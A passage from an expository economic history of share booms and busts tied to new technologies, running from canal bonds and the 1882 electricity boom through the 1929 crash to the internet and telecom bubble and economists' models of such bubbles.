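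Patient holders of the canal states' bonds often did well. English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, finds that most of the defaulting states eventually repaid in full, although their creditors had no practical way to force them. He thinks the states repaid so they could borrow again. Indiana's creditors did worse. In 1847 they accepted the Wabash and Erie Canal in place of half of what they were owed, and railroads soon took the canal's traffic.

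Share prices fell by 25% in the panic of 1873, according to Financial History. The monthly index that Advisor Perspectives uses, which includes dividends and adjusts for inflation, fell by only 13% from its August peak. For shareholders, the choice of railroad mattered more than the crash. The Pennsylvania Railroad paid dividends throughout both waves of default, while shareholders in bankrupt lines often had to put in more money to keep any stake.

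The Northern Pacific's bondholders received preferred shares in 1875, which ranked ahead of ordinary shares for dividends but guaranteed no income. Some bondholders instead used their bonds to buy land from the company, which accepted them at face value even though they were trading at a small fraction of that. A few investors acquired enormous wheat farms in Dakota this way.

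## Electricity, car and radio shares, 1880 to 1932

Electricity had its first share boom in London in 1882, when investors had hardly any existing business to assess. British railway investors in 1845 had been able to look at lines that had paid dividends for several years. The electricity boom lasted about three months and came roughly forty years before electricity raised productivity in factories.

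### The Brush boom of 1882

Charles Brush, a Cleveland engineer, made arc lamps, which give a very bright light by passing current between two carbon rods. By 1881 he had about 80% of the American market. The Anglo-American Brush company bought the rights to his system for most of the rest of the world and sold regional rights to other new companies, which raised money from the public in turn.

According to Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future* (2011), shares in Anglo-American Brush rose by about 220% between April and June 1882, and shares in Hammond, a company that installed Brush's equipment, rose by 480%. By the end of December both had lost 80% of their peak value. *Electric Lighting*, a report from London written during the boom and published in the New Zealand Herald, mentions £4 Brush shares selling at £39.

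Thirty-eight electrical companies issued shares that year. Their shareholders eventually got back 43.5% of the cash they put in, and 18 of the companies returned nothing. Someone who put £100 into each of them, £3,800 in total, would have received £714 by 1914 and still held shares worth £24.

The Economist had warned of this in May, within days of the peak. It was willing to assume that electric light had a vast future, but argued that competition among the rival systems would keep shareholders from getting rich. Nine companies had issued prospectuses that contradicted one another about whose equipment was best.

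Historians have often blamed the crash on the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882 instead. It allowed local authorities to buy out a private electricity supplier after 21 years, paying for the equipment but not for future profits. Share prices do not fit this explanation, because they rose after the first draft of the bill, which allowed companies only seven years, and fell after Parliament extended the period to 21. Buyouts were not disastrous for investors either, since the 17 suppliers that local authorities bought before 1914 returned an average of 9% a year. The Act may still have done harm after the crash. *The False Start*, a later study of the industry, finds that it discouraged investment, with important exceptions.

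Bad management better explains some of the losses. In August, Anglo-American Brush paid out the cash from its sales of regional rights as a special dividend. In December it made calls on its partly paid shares to repay bank loans that shareholders had not known about. *Shorting the Future?* (2020), the published version of Kennedy and Delargy's research, puts much more weight on these decisions than the 2011 draft, which stressed inflated expectations. Investors buying in May could not have foreseen the special dividend, but they needed no inside information to see The Economist's point about competition.

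Investors also backed the wrong use of electricity. They put their money into lighting, while most of the industry's growth from the mid-1880s came from factories and transport. After the boom, they became too pessimistic. For more than a decade, new investment in British electrical companies rarely reached a fifth of its 1882 level, while American and German firms built a lead that Britain never closed.

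### Why factories took forty years

An American factory in 1880 had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this arrangement in steps. Manufacturers first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed nothing else. They then divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The large gains came from the last step, *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer had to support shafts, so they could be lighter buildings on a single floor, and managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them.

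Steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900. The economic historian Paul David made the slow switch to electricity famous. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Old factories still worked, so it did not pay to replace them just to give each machine its own electric motor. Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe then pushed up wages, which gave employers another reason to reorganise their factories.

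Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came.

| Year | Output | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 270 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 426 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 598 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 980 | 322 | 75 |
| 1937 | 1,013 | 376 | 90 |

*Each column is an index with 1879 = 100.*

David and Wright find that the combined productivity of labour and capital in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

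Electricity's contribution to this is less certain. Productivity of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, but wages and assembly lines were changing at the same time, and investment was high. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that the effect on individual factories has been hard to measure because their original census returns no longer exist.

The gains in factories came too late to justify the Brush boom, even if someone had predicted them exactly, because at a discount rate of 6% a profit in 1922 was worth less than a tenth as much in 1882. In the 1920s, share prices rose while the gains were arriving. Nearly every industry was benefiting, so there was a good reason for the whole market to rise, not only the shares of electrical companies.

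### Utility holding companies

Supplying all this power took a lot of capital, and American utilities raised much of it through *holding companies*, which own shares in other companies. Holding companies helped join small local suppliers into regional networks, which made electricity cheaper. They also let promoters control a large business with very little of their own money.

Suppose a power company has plant worth $100 million and earns $6.6 million a year before interest. It has borrowed $60 million at 5%. A holding company buys all its shares for $40 million, borrowing $30 million at 6% and raising the other $10 million from its own shareholders.

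| $ million a year | Normal | Earnings up 10% | Earnings down 10% | Earnings down 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company's earnings | 6.60 | 7.26 | 5.94 | 4.62 |
| After its own interest of 3.00 | 3.60 | 4.26 | 2.94 | 1.62 |
| After the holding company's interest of 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.46 | 1.14 | −0.18 |

A 10% change in the power company's earnings changes the holding company's profit by 37%. If earnings fall by 30%, the holding company cannot pay its interest, even though the power company is still profitable. Anyone with just over $5 million of the holding company's shares controls all $100 million of plant. A third company could borrow to buy those shares, and many companies did this in the 1920s. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled about three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry.

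Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, built one of the largest of these groups from Chicago. In late 1928 he added an investment company, Insull Utility Investments, at the top of the group. Its shares started trading at about $30 in January 1929 and reached roughly $150 in August. In 1930, after the crash, Insull's companies borrowed heavily to buy out a rival investor for $56 million, pledging shares in the group as security. As share prices kept falling, the banks demanded more shares as security, until the companies had none left to pledge. The top companies went into receivership in April 1932.

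American utilities generated only about 14% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, and Insull's main power company in Chicago never defaulted. His investors had been right about the demand for power, but the group had borrowed in such a way that a fall in share prices was enough to ruin them.

### Cars and radio

Investors in cars could lose money for a different reason, even though the technology succeeded. The economist Steven Klepper counted about 270 American carmakers in 1909. Twenty years later, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold more than 70% of the cars. An investor confident in cars in 1909 would most likely have chosen a company that later disappeared, and could not have bought shares in Ford, the most successful carmaker, because it did not sell them to the public until 1956.

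The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the obvious leader in radio. It held the main patents, sold receivers and started a national broadcasting network in 1926. The prices below are adjusted for its five-for-one share split in 1929.

| Date | RCA share price |
|---|---|
| 1926 | around $10 |
| 1928 high | $84 |
| 3 September 1929 | $101 |
| 1932 low | $2.50 |

People who bought RCA shares in 1929 were right that radio would spread. About 40% of American households owned a radio in 1930, and over 80% did by 1940. But RCA paid no dividend on its ordinary shares until 1937. Someone who paid $101 for a share in 1929 would have needed it to be worth about $187 in 1937 to earn 8% a year, and it was worth a small fraction of that.

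RCA is an extreme case, though, and people usually choose it for that reason. General Motors shares fell by 90% between September 1929 and their 1932 low, almost exactly as much as the Dow Jones index of leading industrial shares. Looking at many companies together helps show whether investors overpaid for technology in general.

### What investors paid for patents

Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, did this for the years from 1910 to 1939. He compared the stock market value of companies with their physical assets and with the patents they owned. If two companies each have $100 million of plant, and the one with good patents is worth $160 million while the other is worth $100 million, investors are apparently paying $60 million for the patents. As a formula,

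V/A = 1 + γ × K/A

where V is the company's market value, A is its physical capital, K is its stock of knowledge and γ is the price investors put on a unit of knowledge relative to a dollar of plant.

Counting patents is a poor way to measure K, because most patents are worth very little. Nicholas therefore also used *citations*, the references that later patents make to earlier ones. American patents did not routinely list citations until 1947, so the citations he counted come from patents granted decades after the inventions. If patents still cited a 1925 invention half a century later, it was probably important. Nobody in the 1920s could have seen these citations, so if share prices were higher at companies whose patents later attracted many of them, investors must have had some idea at the time of which inventions mattered.

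Nicholas finds that investors paid considerably more for knowledge in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that they responded to the quality of the inventions. He concludes that innovation was an important cause of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s.

If investors had overvalued technology in particular, companies rich in patents should have fallen further in the crash than companies whose value was mostly in factories and equipment. Nicholas finds no significant change in how investors valued knowledge relative to physical capital. High-technology companies also earned about the same returns as low-technology ones for most of the 1930s. They should have earned less if their shares had been relatively overpriced at the start of the decade.

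These results concern only relative prices. If investors had valued both patents and plant at twice their worth, and the crash had then halved both, the results would look the same. Nicholas has good evidence that investors in the 1920s could tell an important invention from a trivial one, but his comparison cannot show whether the market as a whole was overvalued.

### Was the whole market too high in 1929?

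The Dow Jones index ended 1928 at 300, peaked at 381 on 3 September 1929 and ended that year at 248, according to Rappoport and White's *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* The economic historian Eugene White argued in 1990 that dividends roughly kept up with share prices until early 1928, after which prices rose faster than dividends. He thought no one could have valued shares with confidence, because so many of the leading companies were new or had changed so much.

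Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer found a way around this in 1991. They studied *closed-end funds*, companies that only hold other companies' shares. Such a fund is easy to value by adding up the market prices of the shares it holds. In the summer of 1929, investors were paying around 50% more than this value for shares in the funds themselves. De Long and Shleifer took this premium as a measure of excessive optimism and estimated that the market as a whole was at least 30% too high.

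The first part of their argument is hard to dispute. A buyer who pays $150 for $100 worth of shares has either made a mistake or placed great faith in the fund's managers. The inference from the funds to the whole market is weaker, because the premium shows that funds were expensive compared with shares, and the people who bought funds may not have set the price of General Electric.

Rappoport and White looked at lenders instead. Many investors bought shares with *brokers' loans*, which used the shares as security. By October 1929 these loans came to about $8.5 billion. A lender who lends $60 against a $100 share loses money only if the price falls by more than 40% before they can sell, so the extra interest on such loans depends on how likely a crash seems. This extra interest rose during the boom, and Rappoport and White used it to estimate the size of a possible bubble and the chance that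 it would burst. They found that it behaved as expected if there was a bubble. However, the Federal Reserve was pressing banks to lend less to brokers in 1929, which could have raised the interest even if lenders had not been worried about a crash.

The two economists also tested whether investors were buying favourite shares without much regard for the companies behind them. In *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s*, they report that share prices moved together more than the companies' common prospects could explain. This excess existed before the boom but grew significantly during it, which is consistent with a fad or crowd psychology helping to push up prices.

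McGrattan and Prescott, in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*, argue instead that shares were too cheap even at their peak. They estimated the value of everything American corporations owned, including knowledge and other assets that do not appear in accounts, adjusted it for taxes and compared it with share prices. The value of these unrecorded assets has to be inferred from profits, so the method would overstate it if profits in 1929 were temporarily high.

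Their conclusion supports the economist Irving Fisher, whose reputation suffered badly because he had defended share prices just before the crash. In *The stock market crash*, Fisher still maintained that a "prime reason for expecting future earnings to be greater" was that American industry was applying science and invention as never before. He was right about the science, but whether it justified share prices depends on fairly small differences in expected growth. Shares yielded about 3% in dividends at the peak. If investors wanted a total return of 8%, peak prices made sense only if dividends grew by 5% a year forever. With growth of 3%, shares would have been worth 40% less.

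### Interest rates in the 1920s

Bond investors gave no sign of expecting faster growth. Yields on long-term government bonds fell from about 4.3% in 1922 to 3.3% in 1928, then rose slightly in 1929. Consumer prices ended the period close to where they began, so real yields probably fell by about as much. Under the Ramsey rule, real yields should have risen in a decade when productivity was accelerating. The government was repaying its war debt, which probably explains part of the fall, as with consols after Waterloo.

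Short-term interest rates followed the Federal Reserve. It cut its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, when the economy weakened in 1924, and had raised it to 6% in New York by August 1929. Goldman Sachs concludes from the 1920s and the internet boom that interest rates had more to do with the business cycle than with productivity.

### Technology or the Depression?

Devine's figures suggest that the people who bought shares in 1929 failed to foresee the Depression, rather than misjudging what the new technologies would do. In manufacturing, output per hour rose by another 17% between 1929 and 1937, and output per unit of capital by 21%, but total output rose by only 3% and hours worked fell by 12%. Manufacturers were still becoming more efficient, but they could not find enough customers.

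The buyers had little warning of this. The recession began in August 1929, as the newsletter Capital Gains notes, so it was already under way when the market peaked. But people who bought shares during short recessions earlier in the decade had done well. Much of what made this one so much worse, including the waves of bank failures from 1930, had nothing to do with electricity or radio.

But a temporary slump should not have lowered share prices so much. Suppose again that investors want 8% and expect dividends to grow by 5% a year. If they learn that dividends will be half the expected amount for ten years and then return to their old path, shares should fall by only 12%. The Dow fell by 89% from its 1929 peak, to 41 in July 1932, and did not regain that peak until 1954. By 1932, investors must have believed that much of the loss was permanent, or wanted a far higher return for taking risk.

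Overpricing in 1929 explains much less of the fall. If shares were 30% too high at the peak, as De Long and Shleifer estimated, a full correction would have taken the Dow from 381 to about 293, roughly its level at the end of 1928.

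## Internet and telecom shares, 1995 to 2002

The usual measure of the internet boom is the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all companies on the American exchange where most young technology firms listed their shares. Technology companies made up 65% of the index in 2000, according to Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015).

| Date | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|
| August 1996 | 1,114 |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 |
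| October 2002 | 1,114 |
| 23 April 2015 | 5,056 |
| July 2018 | about 7,500 |

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% from its peak and, as Fortune (2015) reported, took 15 years to pass it. Investors had still not recovered their purchasing power, because after inflation the old peak was equivalent to 6,908 points in 2015 money. The index did not reach its inflation-adjusted peak until 2018, when that was roughly 7,350 points. These figures leave out dividends, which The Money Illusion's *Nasdaq vs. safe investments* (2018) estimates would have added about a fifth by 2018.

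Other shares fell much less at first. By 12 March 2001 the Nasdaq was 62% below its peak, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies was down just over 20% and the Dow 13% (Knowledge at Wharton, 2001). Investors had evidently changed their minds about technology companies in particular. Higher required returns could explain some of the gap, since they most reduce the value of shares whose profits are expected far in the future.

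Internet-only companies had the most extreme share prices. Ofek and Richardson find in *DotCom Mania* that these companies' shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost the whole gain by the end of 2000.

### What Cisco's price required

Cisco makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the world's most valuable company. In the Wall Street Journal's *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000), the finance professor Jeremy Siegel valued it at $452 billion, or 148 times its 1999 profits. Analysts expected those profits to grow by 29.5% a year.

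Long-term government bonds yielded about 6.5%, so suppose an investor wanted 10% a year from Cisco. The company paid no dividend, so the whole return had to come from the share price. After ten years Cisco would have to be worth $452 billion × 1.1¹⁰, or $1,172 billion. The profit needed to support that value depends on the multiple of profits investors would pay for the company in 2010.

| Price in 2010 as a multiple of profits | Profit needed | Growth needed each year |
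|---|---|---|
| 40 | $29 billion | 25% |
| 28.6 (the S&P 500's multiple in March 2000) | $41 billion | 30% |
| 15 | $78 billion | 38% |

Cisco's profits grew about 10% a year, to $7.8 billion in its 2010 financial year. That was a fifth of the profit required in the middle row. The growth rate analysts forecast would have been just enough if Cisco had sustained it for the full ten years and investors had still been paying as much for each dollar of profit as they did in March 2000, but analysts' long-term forecasts usually cover only about five years.

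Internet traffic grew more than a hundredfold over the decade in which Cisco's profits grew 2.6 times, so a lack of demand for Cisco's products wasn't the problem.

By October 2002, investors valued Cisco at around $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares first closed above their 2000 record of $80.06 on 10 December 2025, at $80.25, according to CNBC's *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak* (2025). Cisco had bought back so many shares by then that this price valued the company at only $317 billion. MEXC (2025) puts this at 19 times the profits investors expected for the coming year, which implies profits of about $17 billion, less than half of the $41 billion needed in 2010. Adjusted for inflation, the 2000 record is about $150, well above the $119 that the shares reached in May 2026.

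In an article published on 14 March 2000, four days after the Nasdaq's peak, Siegel argued that neither current nor likely profits justified such prices. As in the electricity boom of 1882, a prominent newspaper published the correct argument within days of the peak.

### Could uncertainty justify the prices?

The calculation for Cisco assumes a single growth rate. Investors in 2000 didn't know what that rate would be, and this uncertainty can itself raise the value of a share.

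Suppose a company is about to pay a dividend of $1 and investors want a return of 10%. If they know dividends will grow by 4% a year forever, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04), or $16.67. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be zero or 8%. The share will be worth either $10 or $50, so a fair price today is $30. Average growth is still 4%, but the price has nearly doubled, because 8% growth adds far more value than zero growth removes.

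Pástor and Veronesi (2006) use this logic to answer the question in their title, *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, with "not necessarily". In an example from their 2004 draft, investors require a 20% return and a share costs 50 times its dividend. Justifying that price takes dividend growth of 18% a year if growth is certain, but an average of only 13.06% if growth is uncertain, with a standard deviation of four percentage points.

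However, this example depends heavily on dividend growth rates that no company could sustain forever. The possible rates run from about 6% to just under 20% a year, and the top tenth of them, in which dividends grow by at least 18.6% a year forever, account for two thirds of the price.

Pástor and Veronesi's full model is more sensible, because in it competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits. They expect this to take 20 years for the Nasdaq as a whole. They measure prices against *book value*, the value of shareholders' investment in the companies' accounts, and at the peak Nasdaq shares cost 8.55 times book value. The model can reproduce this ratio with three assumptions:

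- Nasdaq companies would on average earn a return on book value three percentage points higher than companies on the older exchanges.
- Investors wanted only three points more from the overall share market than from safe bonds.
- Investors were unsure of the Nasdaq's average profitability, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

Without the uncertainty, the first two assumptions justify a ratio of only 4.87. That would put the Nasdaq at about 2,900 instead of 5,049.

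To check whether 3.38 points is a plausible amount of uncertainty, Pástor and Veronesi look at how much share prices moved from day today, since very uncertain investors should react strongly to news. The model implies yearly volatility of about 47%, and actual volatility was between 41% and 47%. This is a success for the model, because older models of share prices could not explain both the level and the volatility. But waves of enthusiasm would also make prices volatile, so the match does not show whether uncertain investors or enthusiastic ones were setting them.

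The assumption about profits is also generous. In late 1999 Nasdaq companies were earning about 10% on book value, compared with 19% on the older exchanges. Pástor and Veronesi reply that companies on the Nasdaq in 1972 earned 1.35 percentage points more than the others over the next 27 years. This supports their assumption that Nasdaq companies would be more profitable, but the difference is less than half of what they assumed.

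They find that Cisco's share price made sense if the company could beat older companies' profitability by four percentage points for an expected 15 years. Yahoo's price implied a one in 152 chance that it would match Microsoft's record of the previous 12 years. Neither belief sounds absurd, and the later collapse of both share prices doesn't refute them, because unlikely successes usually don't happen. The Nasdaq's fall doesn't settle the matter either, because its thousands of companies shared the same uncertainty and so provide only one test.

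### Betting against internet shares

Pessimists can bet against a share by *short selling*, which means borrowing the share, selling it and later buying another to return to the lender. If enough of them do this, they should stop optimists from pushing the price too high.

In practice, betting against internet shares too early was ruinous. Someone who sold $100 of them short at the end of November 1998 was right about where prices would be two years later. But Ofek and Richardson's index rose from 200 to 830 in the first year, so buying the shares back would then have cost $415. Lenders demand more collateral as the price rises, and few investors could have kept providing it.

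Borrowing the shares was also difficult. Short sellers leave the money from the sale with the lender and earn interest on it, at a lower rate when shares are scarce. In February 2000 they earned an average of 4.3% on internet shares and 5.4% on others. Ofek and Richardson treat the difference as a sign that many investors who wanted to borrow shares could not find any, although a difference of one point would not in itself deter anyone who expected prices to halve.

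The scarcity arose partly because most internet shares were not yet for sale. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders, employees and early backers usually sign a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell their own shares for several months. These people knew the companies well, and many wanted to sell. Ofek and Richardson find that in the five trading days up to the end of a lock-up, a company's shares fell 4% relative to other internet shares. Before the crash of March 2000, the longer-run fall was around a third. Investors knew the expiry dates in advance, so in an efficient market prices should already have reflected them.

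By the summer of 2000, lock-ups had ended on almost $300 billion of internet shares. Ofek and Richardson think the resulting sales helped to end the boom, and their index fell from 1,030 to 430 in March and April as the sales increased. The timing fits their explanation, but this is a single episode. Their stronger evidence compares internet companies with one another, which cannot show why they all fell together.

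### Palm and 3Com

The joint hypothesis problem applies to all of this evidence. Lamont and Thaler (2003) avoid it in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* by examining a case where arithmetic alone can show mispricing.

3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. In March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

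- Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06.
- The Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were therefore worth about $145.
- 3Com also held more than $10 a share in cash and securities, besides its own business.
- 3Com closed at $81.81.

Investors were valuing everything 3Com owned apart from Palm at minus $22 billion. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times both explained the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted about two months. Lamont and Thaler found five similar cases among 18 comparable share sales between 1996 and 2000, all of them in technology.

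An investor who bought 3Com and sold Palm short would have made a nearly certain profit, but there were too few Palm shares to borrow. By July, short sellers had borrowed and sold 148% of the shares in public hands, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. Option prices also reflected pessimists' views. On 17 March, an investor could use options to bet against Palm from a price of about $39, while the shares traded at $55.

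Scarcity explains why Palm's price stayed too high, but not why investors paid it when they could have bought the same shares more cheaply through 3Com. At the peak, those investors held about $2.5 billion of Palm, so the proven mistake was small compared with the value of the Nasdaq. Like the overpriced investment funds of 1929, Palm is weak evidence about the rest of the market, including companies like Cisco, whose shares were not scarce.

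### The traffic that doubled every 100 days

Telecom investors relied less on optimism about profits than on the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. A US Department of Commerce report made this claim in April 1998, citing UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks and belonged to the telecom company WorldCom. Andrew Odlyzko, the historian of the British railway boom, worked at AT&T's research laboratories during these years. In a message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, he later traced the figure through a paper by the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

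Slides from CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, suggest that traffic might have grown this fast for a few months in 1995 and 1996. Reliable public figures ended in 1995, when the government-funded network that had carried most of the traffic closed.

By 2000, UUNET was describing growth in capacity rather than demand. That May, O'Dell told a conference at Stanford that his network's capacity doubled every four months. Capacity grows as fast as companies build, so anyone who mistook it for demand could justify any amount of building.

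Odlyzko estimates in *Internet growth* that traffic was actually growing by about 100% a year. That is very fast, but the gap between actual traffic and traffic at the claimed rate would widen quickly.

| Years ahead | Traffic if it doubles every year | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 158 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2,000 times |

A long-distance network takes years to plan and build, so its owners had to size it for future traffic. A company that believed the 100-day claim and built for traffic three years ahead would have built about 250 times the capacity it needed. Even with traffic doubling every year, that capacity would have taken another eight years to fill. According to an MSNBC story summarised in Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, the claim led more than a dozen companies to build expensive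 networks.

Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had published a better estimate of growth, close to 100% a year, in 1998. Business Week still repeated the old claim in October 2000, and Reed Hundt, the chief American telecom regulator until 1997, repeated a version of it in a book that year. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth myths* that nobody ever produced hard data to support it. The 1998 estimate was not enough to change prices, and neither was Lardner's public railway arithmetic in 1846.

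### Unused fibre and unpaid debts

Companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre in the United States during the boom, and estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share in use at under 5%. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than adding extra strands to the cable, so it made sense to bury far more than the first customers needed. New equipment also let one strand carry many signals in different colours of light, which multiplied capacity without more digging.

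TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary telecom networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere.

Much of the money was borrowed, so the mistake about timing bankrupted companies, as it had the Northern Pacific. The price of sending data was falling because so many companies had capacity to sell. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its managers had hidden costs to inflate its profits, so investors had judged the industry partly from false accounts.

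The cables stayed in the ground and under the sea. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network had cost to build. An owner who paid so little can make a profit at prices that ruined the builder. Cheap capacity later helped companies that sent large amounts of data, such as video services. Google bought unused fibre for its own network.

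### What forecasters got wrong in 1999

*Here Are Six Myths That Drove The Boom in Technology Stocks* (Browning and Ip, 2000) lists investors' beliefs, including that there was almost no limit to technology companies' sales and earnings. Market researchers made more precise forecasts, which can be compared with what happened. Of the three forecasts below, the one for internet users is from the Computer Industry Almanac, and the other two are from the research company Forrester.

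| Forecast made in 1999 | Predicted | Actual | Year the prediction came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users worldwide in 2005 | 765 million | about 1 billion | about 2003 |
| American online retail sales in 2004 | $184 billion | about $70 billion | 2011 |
| American online advertising in 2004 | $22 billion | $9.6 billion | 2008 |

People took up the internet faster than predicted but were slower to spend money there. The official figure for retail sales excludes travel bookings, which Forrester counted, so the true shortfall was somewhat smaller than the table shows.

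These delays cost shareholders money, but they account for only part of the fall in prices. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit loses 32% of its value if it arrives four years late and 49% if it arrives seven years late. Internet shares lost about 90% between their peak and the end of 2000. The rest of the fall must have come mostly from investors expecting companies to make less profit from their customers, or demanding a higher return for the risk. Some companies were far from profitable. Priceline, which sold airline tickets online, lost $2.64 in 1999 for every dollar of its book value.

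## Why new-technology shares rise and then fall

Internet shares in 2000, like electrical shares in 1882, fell much further than a few years' delay in profits would justify. Economists have proposed several explanations for such booms and busts. These explanations differ on whether investors overpaid, when prices should fall, and whether anyone could have predicted the fall, so they can be compared with what happened.

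### Risk that spreads with the technology

Pástor and Veronesi, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), explain the pattern without supposing that anyone made a mistake. Unlike in their earlier paper on the Nasdaq, the kind of risk changes as the technology spreads:

1. A few companies try a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. The industry is tiny, so its failure would barely affect investors who own many other assets, and they ask for little extra return.
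2. Good results come in. Expected profits rise, and share prices rise with them.
3. The results are so good that the rest of the economy may switch to the technology. If it then disappoints, everyone will be poorer at once. The risk has become systematic, so investors demand a higher return.
4. The higher return lowers share prices, even if expected profits are still rising.

Suppose a trial of a new technology has a 40% chance of success, and one success in ten leads the whole economy to adopt the technology. If the trial succeeds but the technology stays in a small niche, the company will earn its owners £5 a year for ever, and investors who want a 4% return will pay £125 for it. If the whole economy adopts the technology, the company will earn £6 a year, but investors will want an 8% return and pay only £75. The table ignores any return earned while investors wait for news.

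| Stage | Chance of wide adoption | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 4% | £48 |
| The trial succeeds | 10% | £120 |
| Adoption looks as likely as not | 50% | £100 |
| Adoption is certain | 100% | £75 |

The price falls by more than a third from its peak, although the company ends up earning more than investors expected at the peak.

Investors could not have expected to profit by betting on this fall. Out of 100 such technologies, 60 fail at the trial, 36 settle into a niche and four transform the economy. Someone who sold shares short at £120 in each of the 40 that passed the trial would gain £45 on each of the four and lose £5 on each of the 36, so gains and losses would both total £180. But histories of technological revolutions cover only the four, and in all of them the price rose and then fell. This is why Pástor and Veronesi call such bubbles "observable ex post but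 unpredictable ex ante".

The model implies that the pattern should be strongest for technologies that are very uncertain and spread quickly, and that a new industry's shares should move more closely with the rest of the market as wide adoption approaches. Pástor and Veronesi report support for the model's predictions in US data on railroads from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. In an early working paper, they conclude that railroad share prices were consistent with large-scale adoption by the late 1850s. That date is plausible, since American railroad mileage roughly tripled in the 1850s, but the banking panic of 1857 would have hurt railroad shares whatever investors thought about adoption.

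Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that this mechanism is unlikely to explain bubbles. Using Pástor and Veronesi's own baseline numbers, they find that a boom and bust appears only if the economy has to decide about adoption on a fixed date, and is not a natural result when companies can adopt the technology whenever they like. In the example above, the price reaches £120 only because the good results arrive while adoption is still a remote prospect. If companies switched as soon as the results justified it, the price could go straight from £48 to £75 without a peak. Gutierrez and Ready also searched data from the internet boom for the distinctive evidence this mechanism should produce, and found none.

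The size of the falls is also hard to explain with this mechanism. If shares pay out 2% of their price each year, investors' required return would have to rise by about seven percentage points for prices to fall 78%, as the Nasdaq did, with no change in expected payouts. In Pástor and Veronesi's earlier paper, the entire extra return on the share market was three points. The mechanism also can't explain the Brush boom of 1882, because those shares collapsed decades before electricity was in wide use.

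### A bubble that everyone expects to burst

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, the price always equals the value of expected dividends. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026, revised from a January 2025 paper) instead models an economy in which investors pay more than the dividends are worth, even though they are rational, agree with one another and know that prices will eventually collapse.

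In the simplest version, young people save a fixed share of their income by buying shares from the old. If they save half, shares are always worth half of young people's income, whatever the dividends are. Suppose a new technology makes incomes grow by 5% a year while dividends grow by 2%. After 30 years, shares will cost 2.4 times as much relative to their dividends. An increasing part of the price then depends on reselling the shares to the next generation.

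The technology matures at an unpredictable date. Incomes then drop below their previous path and grow only as fast as dividends. Share prices fall to the level that dividends justify. People buy shares despite this risk because they earn enough while the boom continues. A higher chance of collapse shortens the bubble but does not prevent it.

In the full version, the imbalance arises because new knowledge helps knowledge-intensive work more than unskilled work. New companies sell shares at bubble prices and can spend the money on more research, and what they learn remains useful after the crash. This would explain how a boom could hurt its last buyers but still benefit the economy.

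The full result requires people to be unusually tolerant of risk. They must be willing to accept a coin toss that would either double or halve their income for life, which most people would probably refuse. Bansal and Yaron's model assumes people are up to ten times as averse to risk as someone indifferent to that bet. The timing also fits the internet poorly. The collapse should come when the technology matures, but internet shares collapsed in 2000, about four years before the American productivity boom ended.

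### Stories and inexperienced investors

Goldfarb and Kirsch think that many technology booms were bubbles in the ordinary sense, with investors paying too much because they misunderstood what they were buying. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, point out that earlier researchers mostly studied bubbles without comparing them with similar cases where none occurred. So they took 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, chosen from a list that other researchers had compiled for economic importance, and asked which had bubbles. They identified four conditions that make one more likely:

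- *Uncertainty about who will profit.* In the early 1920s, the money in radio might have come from selling receivers, making transmitters or broadcasting. Department stores ran stations at a loss to attract shoppers.
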